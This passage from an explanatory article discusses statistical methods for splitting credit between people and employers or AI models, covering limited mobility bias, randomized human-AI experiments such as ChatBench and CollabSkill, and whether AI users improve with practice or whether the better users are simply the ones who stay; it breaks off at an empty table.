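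The errors also hide sorting. If a firm's estimated effect is 7 points too high, the estimated effects of the people who stay there are about 7 points too low, because the two have to add up to the same pay. Suppose the true covariance between worker and employer effects is +30, meaning that high earners tend to work at high-paying firms. If the errors have a variance of 50, they lower the estimated covariance to 30 − 50 = −20. It would then look as if high earners tend to work at low-paying firms.

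Economists call this limited mobility bias. Adding more firms and workers doesn't remove it if each firm still has only a few movers. As a rough check, Bonhomme and colleagues recommend in their guide deleting movers at random to see whether the answer changes. In their German example, the correlation between worker and employer effects is low or negative in small samples but positive and quite large as more workers are added back.

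### The leave-out correction

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, estimate how much spread the noise has added and subtract it:

corrected variance = variance of the estimated effects − sum of (influence × noise variance)

The sum runs over every observation of a worker's pay. An observation's influence is how strongly its noise affects the estimated spread, which one can calculate from who worked where. Its noise variance is harder to estimate. The gap between the observation and the model's prediction tends to understate the noise, because the model was fitted to that same observation. At a firm with one or two movers, the model may fit their pay almost perfectly, including the part due to luck.

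For each observation, Kline and colleagues refit the model without it, predict the missing pay from the remaining data, and multiply the actual pay by the prediction error. On average, this product equals the observation's noise variance, because that observation's noise did not affect the prediction. A single product can be far off, or even negative, but the errors largely cancel over hundreds of thousands of observations. Unlike an older correction, this one does not assume that everyone's pay is equally noisy.

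The method only works if every firm stays connected when any one worker is removed. The three-firm example fails, since without Ben nothing links firm 2 to the rest. In records from the Veneto region of Italy, this requirement cost Kline and colleagues roughly half of the connected firms and 30% of the workers. For those who remained, the correction changed the results considerably:

| Workers in Veneto | Employer effects' share of pay variance, before and after correction | Correlation of worker and employer effects, before and after correction |
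|---|---|---|
| All | 19% → 13% | 0.06 → 0.28 |
| Younger (18 to 34 in 1999) | 31% → 18% | −0.10 → 0.21 |
| Older (35 to 64 in 1999) | 16% → 8% | −0.03 → 0.27 |

Before the correction, the estimates for Veneto suggested almost no sorting, or slightly negative sorting. Other countries show the same pattern. Earlier studies mostly put employers' share of pay variance at 15 to 25%, whereas the corrected estimates of Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues range from 5 to 16% across five countries and two methods. Sorting was positive in all five countries. *High Wage Workers Work for High Wage Firms* (Borovičková and Shimer, 2019) used a different method and found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 in Austria, where the standard estimator suggests none.

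The correction removes only noise, so the corrected figures will still be wrong if people move for reasons that bias the estimates or if an important control is missing. *Generalized AKM* (Del Prato, Korobka and Zacchia, 2026) shows how much the controls can matter. In Portuguese data, sorting accounted for 8.0% of the variance in pay after the noise correction. Adding controls for age, education, job qualification and firms' inputs cut this to 4.7%. Allowing the same controls to take more flexible mathematical forms lowered it only slightly further, to just over 4%, so the choice of controls mattered much more than their form.

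### When the best employer depends on the worker

The additive model assumes that a given move changes everyone's pay by the same percentage. Suppose half of all workers earn 6 points more at firm 1, the other half earn 6 points more at firm 2, and people move to the firm that suits them. Every mover gains 6 points. Because the gains are equal in both directions, the model estimates the same employer effect for both firms and attributes the gains to noise or a general benefit of moving, even though every worker's pay depends on which firm they work for.

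The symmetry check would catch a case this extreme, and real pay looks much closer to additive. When Card and colleagues gave every pairing of worker and employer its own constant, the model fitted only slightly better. The Swedish study allowed for match effects more directly. It grouped firms with similar pay distributions into classes, divided workers into types, and let each combination of type and class have its own level of pay. Grouping the firms also gives each class many more movers than a single firm has. The additive model was a good approximation, with some departures among lower-paid types of worker. A worker's previous employer also affected their pay in the next job, which the additive model rules out.

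Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, found a larger role for match effects in Portugal. They grouped workers by traits such as education and occupation, and firms by traits such as size and productivity. Interactions between worker and firm groups accounted for 7.3% of the variance in pay. Sorting accounted for 11.6%, compared with 7.2% in the uncorrected additive model. The 11.6% is far above the 4.7% in *Generalized AKM*, also from Portugal, but the two papers measure sorting differently. If graduates cluster in high-paying firms, *TWICE* counts that as sorting, whereas *Generalized AKM* removes the effect of education first.

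### Users who switch AI models

In a usage log, users take the place of workers and models take the place of employers. The sample sizes are far more favourable than in the labour market, because a few models share a very large number of users. Suppose 10,000 people switch from model A to model B, and an analyst compares one session with each. With a success rate near 70%, the difference between two single sessions has a standard deviation of about 65 points. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces this to about 0.65 points. An estimate of one user's success rate from four sessions will typically be off by 23 points.

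Limited mobility bias should therefore have little effect on the estimated spread of model effects. Problems could still arise with a model that few people switch to or from, or with a company that allows its staff only one model, since its users may form a group unconnected to the rest of the data. User effects are still noisy, which can hide sorting. In the earlier example of users with four sessions each, noise inflated the standard deviation of their success rates from 10 points to 25. A true correlation of 0.3 between user and model effects would then appear as 0.12.

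Exogenous mobility is harder to defend for AI users than for workers. Workers' pay is usually steady from month to month, but AI users may well switch models after a run of bad luck, and their rebound then looks like a model effect. If people switch in both directions, an analyst can remove some of this bias. Suppose model B is 5 points better than model A and everyone who switches rebounds by 10 points. People who switch from A to B gain 15 points, and those who switch from B to A gain 5. Half the difference between these gains is 5 points, the true model effect. This works only if the rebound is equally large in both directions, and it can't correct for people who switch because they have started a harder project.

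Comparing people who switch also fails when nearly everyone moves the same way, as they do after a new release. Suppose a company replaces model A with model B for all its users on 1 June, and the success rate rises from 70% to 76%. The rise could come from a better model, a redesigned interface, or students finishing their exams and bringing easier questions. Because nobody used A in June, no amount of data can separate the effect of the model from the effects of other changes that month. Wage studies can estimate the effect of the calendar year because some workers stay with the same employer while others move in both directions. If some users keep A for a while, their results show how success rates changed in June without the new model, but people who choose to keep an old model may differ from those who don't.

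Unannounced updates to a model cause a similar problem. The German records assign a new identifier whenever a workplace changes owner, and Card and colleagues treat the workplace as a new employer from then on, in case the new owner pays differently. If the new owner pays the same, this makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. An analyst with access to version numbers could likewise treat each version as a separate model.

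Unlike workers, who mostly hold one job at a time, AI users can use several models in the same week. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a parallel in banking, where firms borrow from several banks at once, so economists can estimate a separate effect for each firm in each period. An analyst could likewise estimate a separate effect for each user in each week. Models would then be compared only within the same user's week, so neither the user's growing skill nor the exam season would distort the comparison much. The user would still choose which model to use for each task, and a company would have to assign models at random to remove that choice.

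## Pairing people and models at random: three attempts to split the credit

Several research teams have assigned models to users at random instead of letting users choose. This prevents sorting, but dividing a joint result between person and model takes further work.

### Better images or better prompts?

*As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with image generators. The experiment randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote their prompts. Nobody knew which one they had. Each person saw a target image and wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible.

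People using the ordinary DALL-E 3 got about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, so the improvement could have come from the generator, the prompts or both. To find out, the researchers ran each group's prompts through the other group's generator. The results are in the published version of the study, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the gain in similarity to the target, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

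| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0163 |

Upgrading the generator while keeping the old prompts accounts for 0.0084, or 51%, of the total gain. Changing to the new prompts adds 0.0079, or about 48%. (The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.) The second step compares prompts by different people, so it depends on random assignment having made the two groups alike.

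Both steps count toward the model effect, since a person who moves to a better model benefits from the new model and from any change in how they use it. Jahani and colleagues, however, use "model effect" only for the first step.

The even split depends on the order of the steps. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the new generator then adds 0.0143, raising its share to 88%. Most of the benefit of the longer prompts appears only with a generator that can follow them, so no calculation can assign that benefit to the prompts or the generator alone. The even split's estimate for the prompts is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, from a small part of the total gain to most of it.

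In 2025 the team ran a second experiment, in which 1,857 people designed logos from a short brief. The generator accounted for about 93% of the gain and the prompts for 7%, and reversing the order made little difference. Jahani and colleagues suggest that prompting matters more when there is a fixed target. The experiments also differed in scoring, with a small AI model judging the logos in pairs.

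Automatic prompt rewriting complicates the split further. In the image-copying task, it cancelled 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, probably because it added details that were not in the target image. A company that changes a hidden step like this can change users' results even when the model and the users' prompts stay the same.

The image generators had no memory of earlier prompts, so researchers could rerun each prompt separately. Reruns don't work for conversations, so researchers have to observe real people using each model.

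### Two chatbots and 396 exam questions

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) did this with 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Each participant answered some questions alone and others while chatting with an AI, and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a subject, a set of questions and a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

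When the models answered the questions alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. The lead shrank to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 points among participants who had to try each question before asking the chatbot. A buyer who relied on the scores of the models tested alone would therefore have expected three to five times the actual benefit of the better model.

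Chang and colleagues found two reasons in the conversations. People often left out part of the question or phrased it ambiguously, which hurt GPT-4o because it would usually have answered the full question correctly. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes to catch.

The models' solo results also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with help. The correlation across questions was about 0.45. If people with AI had performed like the AI alone, the correlation would have been about 0.9, even allowing for noise.

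Each participant used only one of the two models, so no switchers connect them, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare the models. It doesn't show how a particular person would have done with the other model, so it can't be used to measure match effects for individuals.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without one of the two models used in ChatBench. The subjects also match, so the two papers probably use the same conversations and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

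They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. Someone who answers hard questions correctly gets more credit than someone who answers the same number of easy ones. In simplified form, their model has two equations:

log-odds of a correct answer alone = solo ability − question difficulty

log-odds of a correct answer with AI = ability with AI + model's contribution − question difficulty

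Log-odds are another way to write a probability. Zero means 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%.

Suppose Dana and Emil both have a solo ability of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 1. Each has a 27% chance of answering it correctly alone. The AI model contributes 1, Dana's ability with AI is 0.5, and Emil's is −0.5. Dana's log-odds with the AI are 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, a 62% chance. Emil's are −0.5, a 38% chance. The same assistant therefore raises Dana's chance by 35 percentage points and Emil's by 11.

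This version predicts people's answers better than one that gives each person a single ability. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports an advantage of 50.9 units of log predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 10.2. An advantage of about five standard errors is strong evidence that the abilities differ, though they could still be closely related.

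A second piece of evidence is that people with stronger theory of mind did better when working with AI but not when working alone. Theory of mind here means the ability to work out what someone else knows and adapt to it. Participants also did not seem to be merely copying the AI's answers, because they improved even on questions the model could not answer by itself. Some of this improvement may have come from having a second try at a multiple-choice question.

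Because nobody used both models, "ability with AI" combines general skill at using AI with how well a person suited the model they were assigned. If Emil had been assigned the other model, his estimated ability might have been higher. Separating skill from fit would require each person to work with several models.

Riedl and Weidmann found that, after accounting for ability and question difficulty, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. These figures are assistance effects, and the 6-point difference between them is the model effect. For these questions, having an assistant mattered much more than which one it was, although GPT-4o was far better than Llama when each worked alone.

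Less able people gained the most, while the most able still had the highest scores with AI. Part of this pattern could come from the percentage scale. If an assistant adds the same 1.5 to everyone's log-odds in the statistical model, a person who starts at 27% rises to 62%, a gain of 35 points, while a person who starts at 73% rises to 92%, a gain of 19 points.

Both chatbots are old and far weaker than current models, so the 29 and 23 points are a useful example of the method but a poor estimate of what an assistant adds today.

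### CollabSkill: the same workers with several agents

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic work and let people use more than one AI system. They hired 93 American workers through the freelance site Upwork and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For each task, they randomly assigned the worker one of five AI agents, which are systems that can use software and carry out several steps by themselves. The study produced 386 sessions, about four per worker and 77 per agent.

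An automated grader scored the finished files from 0 to 100. It used Gemini CLI to write a marking scheme for each task, then averaged the marks of Gemini CLI and Claude Code. On a sample of 135 files, its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with scores from official marking schemes, or 0.72 excluding three outliers.

The statistical model behind the ranking is additive:

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + noise

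Before the first session, each agent and worker has a prior, which is a starting guess about their skill together with a variance that expresses how uncertain the guess is. After each session, the method compares the score with the sum of the two guesses. It then divides the surprise in proportion to the variances:

agent's share = agent variance ÷ (agent variance + worker variance + noise variance)

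Suppose the agent's variance is 4, the worker's is 36 and the noise variance is 60, and the score is 10 points higher than expected. The agent's share is 4/100, so its estimate rises by 0.4 points. The worker's share is 36/100, so theirs rises by 3.6 points. The method treats the other 6 points as luck. If the first two variances were the other way round, the agent would get 3.6 points and the worker 0.4 for exactly the same result. (Later updates also take into account that earlier sessions have linked the two estimates.)

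The split of credit therefore depends partly on the prior. The prior matters less for comparisons between agents as sessions accumulate, because many workers use several agents and the method can compare each worker's results across them. Shao and colleagues gave every agent and worker the same starting variance, so the method splits the first surprise equally between agent and worker. Agents then accumulate sessions much faster than workers do, so their variances shrink faster and the method assigns more of each later surprise to the worker.

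But the prior alone determines how points are split between workers and agents as groups, since moving the same number of points from every worker to every agent would not change the fit. CollabSkill's prior puts everyone near zero, and it penalizes moving five agents far from zero less than moving 93 workers equally far. With an average session score of 78.6, this puts the average agent at about 75 and the average worker at about 4. The published agent estimates average 73, close to this calculation. These averages don't show that the agents did nearly all the work, and Shao and colleagues say that scores are meaningful only within a group.

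### Does the best agent alone make the best partner?

The agents' ranking is more informative than their absolute scores. The table shows the ranking next to the scores of three agents that Shao and colleagues also ran without a worker on the study's 165 tasks.

| Agent | Estimated skill with workers | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 77.2 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 75.2 | 77.2 |
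| Codex | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.6 | not tested |
| Gemini CLI | 70.0 | 79.4 |

For the three agents tested both ways, the order reverses completely. But their solo scores span only 2.3 points, and Codex leads Claude Code by less than one, which could easily be luck. Public benchmarks give better evidence that Codex was stronger alone. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, Codex scored 49.7% and Claude Code 42.5%, and Codex also led on two coding benchmarks. Gemini CLI's solo lead is less convincing, because it came last of the three on two of those three benchmarks.

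Claude Code and Gemini CLI helped to grade their own work, which may have given them an advantage over Codex and Manus. Averaging two judges' scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. However, a strong bias toward Claude would probably also have raised Claude Code's solo score, which was the lowest of the three. Newer models have since replaced the early 2026 models these agents used, so the ranking is already out of date.

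Claude Cowork and Claude Code used the same underlying model, but Cowork has a graphical interface and Claude Code runs in a text terminal. Shao and colleagues conclude that the graphical interface made the agent a better partner. Under their statistical model, the probability that Cowork is better than Claude Code is more than 99.9%, and so is the probability that Claude Code is better than Codex.

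### How certain is the ranking?

Shao and colleagues also checked the ranking by bootstrap resampling. They drew a new set of sessions at random from the original 386, allowing repeats, recalculated the ranking, and did this 10,000 times. Cowork came first in 71.3% of the samples and Claude Code in 23.3%. Cowork therefore beat Claude Code in somewhere between 71.3% and 76.7% of the samples, far below the 99.9% implied by the model.

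The noise variance probably explains the discrepancy. Shao and colleagues do not state the value they used, but their results imply an upper limit. Averaging 77 sessions divides the noise in one session by the square root of 77, or about 8.8. The reported uncertainty for each agent is about 0.15 points, so the assumed noise can't be much more than 0.15 × 8.8 = 1.3 points per session.

The actual scores varied much more. Scores averaged 84.7 in sessions where the worker told the agent who the audience was and 68.1 in the others, and the correlation between specifying the audience and the score was 0.345. These figures imply that session scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Some of this spread comes from real differences between workers and agents. But if the noise were only about 1 point, a worker using the same agent would get almost the same score on every task, which is hard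 to believe.

With a more plausible noise of 20 points per session, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 20 × √(2/77) = 3.2 points. Cowork leads Claude Code by 2.0 points, so the chance that Cowork is truly better falls to about 73%, close to the bootstrap result. Claude Code leads Codex by 3.5 points, so the chance that Claude Code is truly better is about 86%. The reversal between Claude Code and Codex may well be real, but it isn't certain, and the evidence for the graphical interface is weaker.

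Shao and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after leaving out each worker in turn, and then each task. The top two agents never changed places, so their order did not depend on any single worker or task. But removing one of 93 workers changes the data too little to show how much chance in the whole sample affected the ranking.

The model needs a much wider prior as well as a larger noise variance. The prior variance of 1 means that agents should rarely score more than 2 or 3 points from zero, so with a realistic amount of noise, the prior would pull an agent's estimate most of the way from 75 toward zero. An analyst could estimate the spread of agents from the data, but five agents are too few to do this precisely. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, 2026) examines the similar risk of using item response theory to draw conclusions from small sets of models.

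Other researchers can now test these choices. The team announced the release of the session records and rating code in August 2026 on the wider project's website, Collaborative Gym's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration*.

### Did the best workers beat the agents, or were they lucky?

Shao and colleagues also compared each worker's results with those of the same agent working alone. They divided the workers into quarters by estimated skill. The top quarter beat the solo agent 74% of the time and the bottom quarter only 27%, which suggests that some people improve an agent's results a lot and others make them worse.

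The comparison is partly circular because the researchers estimated workers' skill from the same sessions. A worker who had a few lucky sessions gets a high skill estimate, and those lucky sessions then count as wins for the skilled group.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose all workers are equally skilled, have four sessions each, and differ in score only by luck. We sort the workers into quarters by average score and compare each session with a solo run that varies just as much. The top quarter's sessions will beat the solo run about 68% of the time, and the bottom quarter's about 32%. If the solo scores don't vary at all, the figures become 76% and 24%, a larger gap than the one in the study. The effect would be smaller if much of the luck came from drawing easy tasks, because an easy task helps the solo agent too.

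The 74% and 27% therefore can't show that workers' skill matters, let alone how much. A fairer test would estimate each worker's skill from some of their sessions and calculate the win rate from the others. The same problem arises when a classifier is used to infer both a user's expertise and their success from one transcript.

There is some independent evidence that workers really differed in skill. Participants who rated themselves more familiar with language models had higher estimated skill, with a correlation of about 0.3. They gave these ratings before the study, so luck in the sessions can't explain the correlation.

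The estimates of workers' skill can also reflect how difficult their tasks were. Agents were assigned at random, but tasks had to match each worker's occupation, and the statistical model has no term for task difficulty. If the grader is stricter with investment banking tasks than with sales tasks, bankers will seem worse at using AI. The ranking of agents avoids this bias because each agent has the same chance of getting a difficult task.

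Even the comparison between agents was no longer perfectly random by the end, because workers could skip a task if they couldn't install the agent, and could leave the study early. The 386 completed sessions are 83% of what 93 workers would have produced at five tasks each. If less technical people gave up more often when assigned a terminal-based agent, the workers who remained would have made those agents look better.

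### What happens when people choose their own model

Both CollabSkill and Riedl and Weidmann's analysis use hierarchical models, which usually assume that a person's skill is unrelated to which AI model they use. Random pairing makes this assumption true, but it may be badly wrong in a large usage log, where people choose which AI model to use.

Suppose agents A and B are equally good. A's 1,000 users average 6 points above the mean in skill, B's 1,000 users average 6 points below it, and nobody uses both. Each user has four sessions. The variances are still 4 for agents, 36 for users and 60 for noise.

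If users' skills are unrelated to the choice of agent, the average skill of 1,000 users has a variance of only 36/1,000 = 0.036, and the noise in 4,000 sessions adds 60/4,000 = 0.015. The agent's share of the 6 points is therefore 4/(4 + 0.036 + 0.015), or 99%, compared with 4% of a single surprise in the earlier example. Under the model's assumptions, so many users are very unlikely to be above average by chance, so the agent must be responsible for almost all of the difference.

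The model therefore estimates that A is 5.9 points above average and B 5.9 below, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 points each. Both agents are actually average. More users would make these wrong estimates look even more certain. A model with user fixed effects would be better in this case because it would give no estimate.

Having users try both agents reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose all users now work with both, but those with a skill of +6 have three quarters of their sessions with A, and those with a skill of −6 have three quarters of theirs with B. The agents are still equally good, so the correct difference is zero.

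| Method | Estimated lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | 6.0 points |
| Hierarchical model, 4 sessions per user | 2.1 points |
| Hierarchical model, 40 sessions per user | 0.3 points |
| User fixed effects | 0 points |

With only four sessions per user, the hierarchical model shrinks the skill estimates heavily, so it attributes some of the experts' skill to A, the agent they use most. With forty sessions per user, there is much less uncertainty about skill, and the model misattributes much less of it. Adding more users with four sessions each reduces the noise in the 2.1-point estimate but does not change the bias.

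An analyst can correct the estimate in this example by adding each user's share of sessions with A to the hierarchical model. The model can then account for the greater skill of people who use A more, and its estimate of the difference between the agents falls to zero. This correction still requires people who use both agents.

The repair corrects only for lasting differences between users, so A will still look worse than it is if people take their harder tasks to it. Pairing people, models and tasks at random removes this bias too. For tasks that neither a person nor an AI could attempt alone, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* recommends pairing them at random, ideally repeatedly, and using other tasks to rate each partner's skill.

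## Do people get better with practice, or do the better users stay?

The comparisons so far have treated a person's skill with AI as fixed. But people may learn by using an assistant, in which case the user effect grows with practice. A usage log records the age of every account, but comparing old accounts with new ones doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because people with old accounts also signed up earlier and didn't quit.

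### Older accounts succeed more often

For *Learning curves*, Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using a simple regression:

success = newer users' average + gap × (1 for an older account, 0 for a newer one) + noise

Success is 1 if Claude judged the conversation successful and 0 if not, so the gap is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Anthropic ran the regression three times with different controls.

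| Controls | What the regression compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | All conversations from older accounts with all those from newer ones | About 5 points |
| Task fixed effects | Older and newer accounts within the same occupational task and the same narrow cluster of requests | About 3 points |
| Full controls | The same, adjusting also for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, coursework or personal | About 4 points |

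The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3 because people with older accounts bring more of the tasks that tend to succeed for anyone. It then rises to 4, perhaps because they also use Claude more for work, and work requests may be harder to get right than personal ones.

Anthropic's summary gives the gap as a "10% higher success rate", which is a relative figure. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) transcribes the underlying rates as 66.7% and 73.1%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points, which is slightly more than the first regression shows.

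Anthropic thinks longer-standing users may do better because they "have better learned to extract what they want from AI". They go back and forth with Claude more and are less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. They still do better when Anthropic accounts for the task, country and model, and the results are similar with other definitions of a long-standing user.

The controls might even hide some learning. Users may learn which requests Claude handles well and stop bringing the others, but comparing people within the same task removes that benefit from the estimate.

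But Anthropic warns that early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and that its data leave out everyone who signed up a year ago and has since stopped using Claude. The Decoder's news story *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* described getting good results from AI as "a skill that improves with practice", although it mentioned early adopters further down.

Another Anthropic finding suggests that the two groups are different kinds of people. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost a year for each year since sign-up. Using a chatbot for a year probably doesn't change anyone's writing that much, though people might bring more demanding tasks as they gain confidence.

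### How the average can rise when nobody learns

Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half of them succeed 60% of the time and half 80%, and none of them ever improves. Their average is 70%. After six months, 70% of the weaker group and 20% of the stronger group have left, so 150 weaker and 400 stronger users remain. The average among those still there is

(150 × 60 + 400 × 80) ÷ 550 = 74.5%.

The users who stay do 4.5 points better than new users from the same population, which is about the size of the gap Anthropic reported. Task fixed effects wouldn't reduce the difference if both groups bring the same tasks.

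However, the example depends on a strong link between failing and leaving. If 50% of the weaker group and 40% of the stronger group had left, the average would have risen only to 70.9%. Survivorship could therefore explain all of the gap or very little of it, depending on who quits.

There is some evidence that people who stay differ from the start. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 users of WildChat, a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. People who phrased their first few requests in more varied ways used the service for longer. Each 0.01 increase in the average difference between a user's phrasings, on a scale where identical phrasings score zero, was associated with about 5 or 6% more days of use. The researchers did not measure success, so this doesn't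 show that the people who stayed were better users, only that they already differed in their first week or so.

The other problem is the cohort effect, a lasting difference between people who signed up at different times. Suppose people who joined in early 2025 succeed 75% of the time, people who joined in 2026 succeed 70% of the time, and neither rate ever changes. The older accounts will lead by 5 percentage points even if nobody learns or quits.

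An account's age is the date of the conversation minus the sign-up date. In data from a single week, the conversation dates are nearly the same for everyone, so anyone with six more months of practice also signed up six months earlier. More conversations from that week wouldn't help separate the effect of practice from the effect of signing up earlier. Anthropic would need controls that capture how early adopters differ, and its log may not contain them.

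The week Anthropic chose may have made the cohorts less alike than usual, because it overlapped with the company's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Some of the newer group had therefore hardly used Claude, and they may also have been more casual users than the people who signed up without an advertisement.

Oster (2018), in *Behavioral Feedback*, found a similar pattern in research on diet and vitamins. When health recommendations changed, the kind of people who followed them also changed, and the estimated benefits changed in the same way. Adjusting for people's recorded traits did not fully remove the bias.

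### Microsoft followed the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared people with their earlier selves, using records from April to September 2024 from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Their sample of 11,905 people excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months, so most were probably new to it. To keep people who tried the chatbot only once or twice from dominating the sample, they drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active for 50 or more days.

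Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each conversation completed the user's task. They then divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last.

The completion rate rose by only 0 to 2% within users. This is a relative change, so a user who started at 70% would gain at most 1.4 percentage points. Changes in the whole user population over the same months were about three times larger than changes within users, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger.

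New arrivals caused most of the population trend. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this by grouping people who used Copilot on only one to four days, and so had little time to learn, by when they started. The later starters wrote longer sentences and completed more tasks, much as the whole population did later in the year.

Later arrivals seem to have been better users on Copilot, which is the opposite of what Anthropic suspects about its own users. When later arrivals are better, comparing old and new accounts in a single week will make practice look less useful than it is, so we can't assume that cohort effects always favor older accounts.

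Heavy Copilot users completed a larger share of their tasks than light users did, starting with their first conversations. The gap remained within types of task, at 19 percentage points for summarisation requests and 5 points for requests to write or edit text, and there was very little learning to explain it. Anthropic's 3-point gap could have arisen in a similar way, although the Copilot comparison was between heavy and light users rather than old and new accounts, and its control for task, with only nine types, was much coarser than Anthropic's.

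A flat line for each user doesn't rule out learning. For someone active on 40 days, the first part of the record covers ten days, and most of the learning may happen in the first two or three. Zhu and colleagues found that within about five sessions, the typical user had two to four ways of phrasing a request and rarely added another, while continuing to bring new kinds of task. Any learning in how people word their prompts may therefore be over almost immediately. People could still get better at judging answers or asking follow-up questions, but the WildChat study did not examine these skills because it looked only at the opening message of each conversation.

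People who quit can also distort the comparison. If someone quits because of a run of failures, those failures fall in the last part of their record and make them look as if they got worse. Harder tasks could also have hidden some improvement. Users' sentences grew 6 to 10% longer over time, which might mean they were asking for more. But any improvement Microsoft made to Copilot during those months would have raised completion even if users learned nothing.

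### What counted as "completed"

The completion label is a weak point of the Copilot study. To check it, Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled a sample of 300 WildChat conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed, without seeing the AI's verdict. They agreed with each other on only 62% of the conversations they both labelled. Given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

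(62 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49) = 0.25

Zero would mean no better than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Most of their disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user only types "Hi" and the chatbot offers to help. One of the two tended to call these completed and the other did not. The AI often marked them as incomplete, so its label partly measured whether the user had a concrete task. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this and treat completion as a stand-in for how concrete the task was. Part of heavy users' higher completion rate may therefore come from having fewer conversations with no real task.

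The AI agreed with the two researchers on 52% and 39% of the sample. But the sample contained equal numbers of conversations with each AI label, while most real conversations are labeled "completed". Adjusting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate agreement of 72% and 81% on an ordinary mix of WildChat conversations. They did not repeat the check on Copilot's conversations.

A poor label can also hide real learning. Suppose an AI judge marks 90% of real successes as successful, but also 40% of real failures. If a user's true success rate rises from 70% to 74%, the judge's figure rises from 75% to 77%, only half the real improvement.

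Claude's judgments of its own conversations could have similar faults. If people with older accounts write clearer and more specific requests, a judge that rewards specificity will score their conversations higher, even if their results are no more useful.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Anthropic found a gap of 3 to 5 points between groups of people, while Microsoft's data show a change of perhaps a point within individuals. These figures measure different quantities. As Hicke and Tomlinson point out, Anthropic's result is a difference between cohorts, which need not mean that any individual changed.

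The periods of practice barely overlap either, since no Copilot user in the study had more than six months of experience and Anthropic's high-experience group starts at six months. Copilot in 2024 was a free chatbot attached to a search engine, and over 60% of its conversations at the start of the study were simple factual lookups. Claude in 2026 could do far more, so it probably gave people more to learn. The two studies also used different AI judges, with different definitions of success, to score the conversations.

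The Copilot data still count against the simplest reading of Anthropic's result, because they show that users can differ greatly even when individuals hardly change. Selection probably accounts for some of the gap on Claude, but it is much harder to say how much.

WildChat can't show whether people improve with practice or the better users stay. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that it identifies people only by hashed IP addresses, which can count one person as several or several people as one.

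### Can a stable estimate rule out hidden differences?

Anthropic argues that its controls rule out the simple explanations, such as a difference in tasks. Readers often infer from such a result that the gap would probably remain even after controlling for differences we can't see. Economists have worked out when this inference is reasonable.

In *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, Altonji, Elder and Taber (2000) studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States help their pupils or merely attract pupils who would have done well elsewhere. They asked how strong the hidden selection would have to be, relative to the selection they could observe, to account for the whole effect. They concluded that the schools substantially raise the chance of graduating, but found little evidence of an effect on test scores.

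*Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (Oster, 2016) turned the idea into a correction that also uses R-squared, the share of variation in the outcome that a regression explains. In the simplest version, each percentage point of variation explained by hidden factors changes the estimate as much as a point explained by recorded factors.

Take Anthropic's fall from 5 points to 3, and suppose that the task controls raised R-squared from almost zero to 10%. (This figure is invented.) The controls then removed 2 points of the gap for 10% of the variation, or 0.2 points for each 1%. The corrected gap depends on how much of the variation in success one could explain by knowing everything relevant about the users and their tasks:

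| Variation that all relevant factors would explain | Corrected gap |
|---|---|
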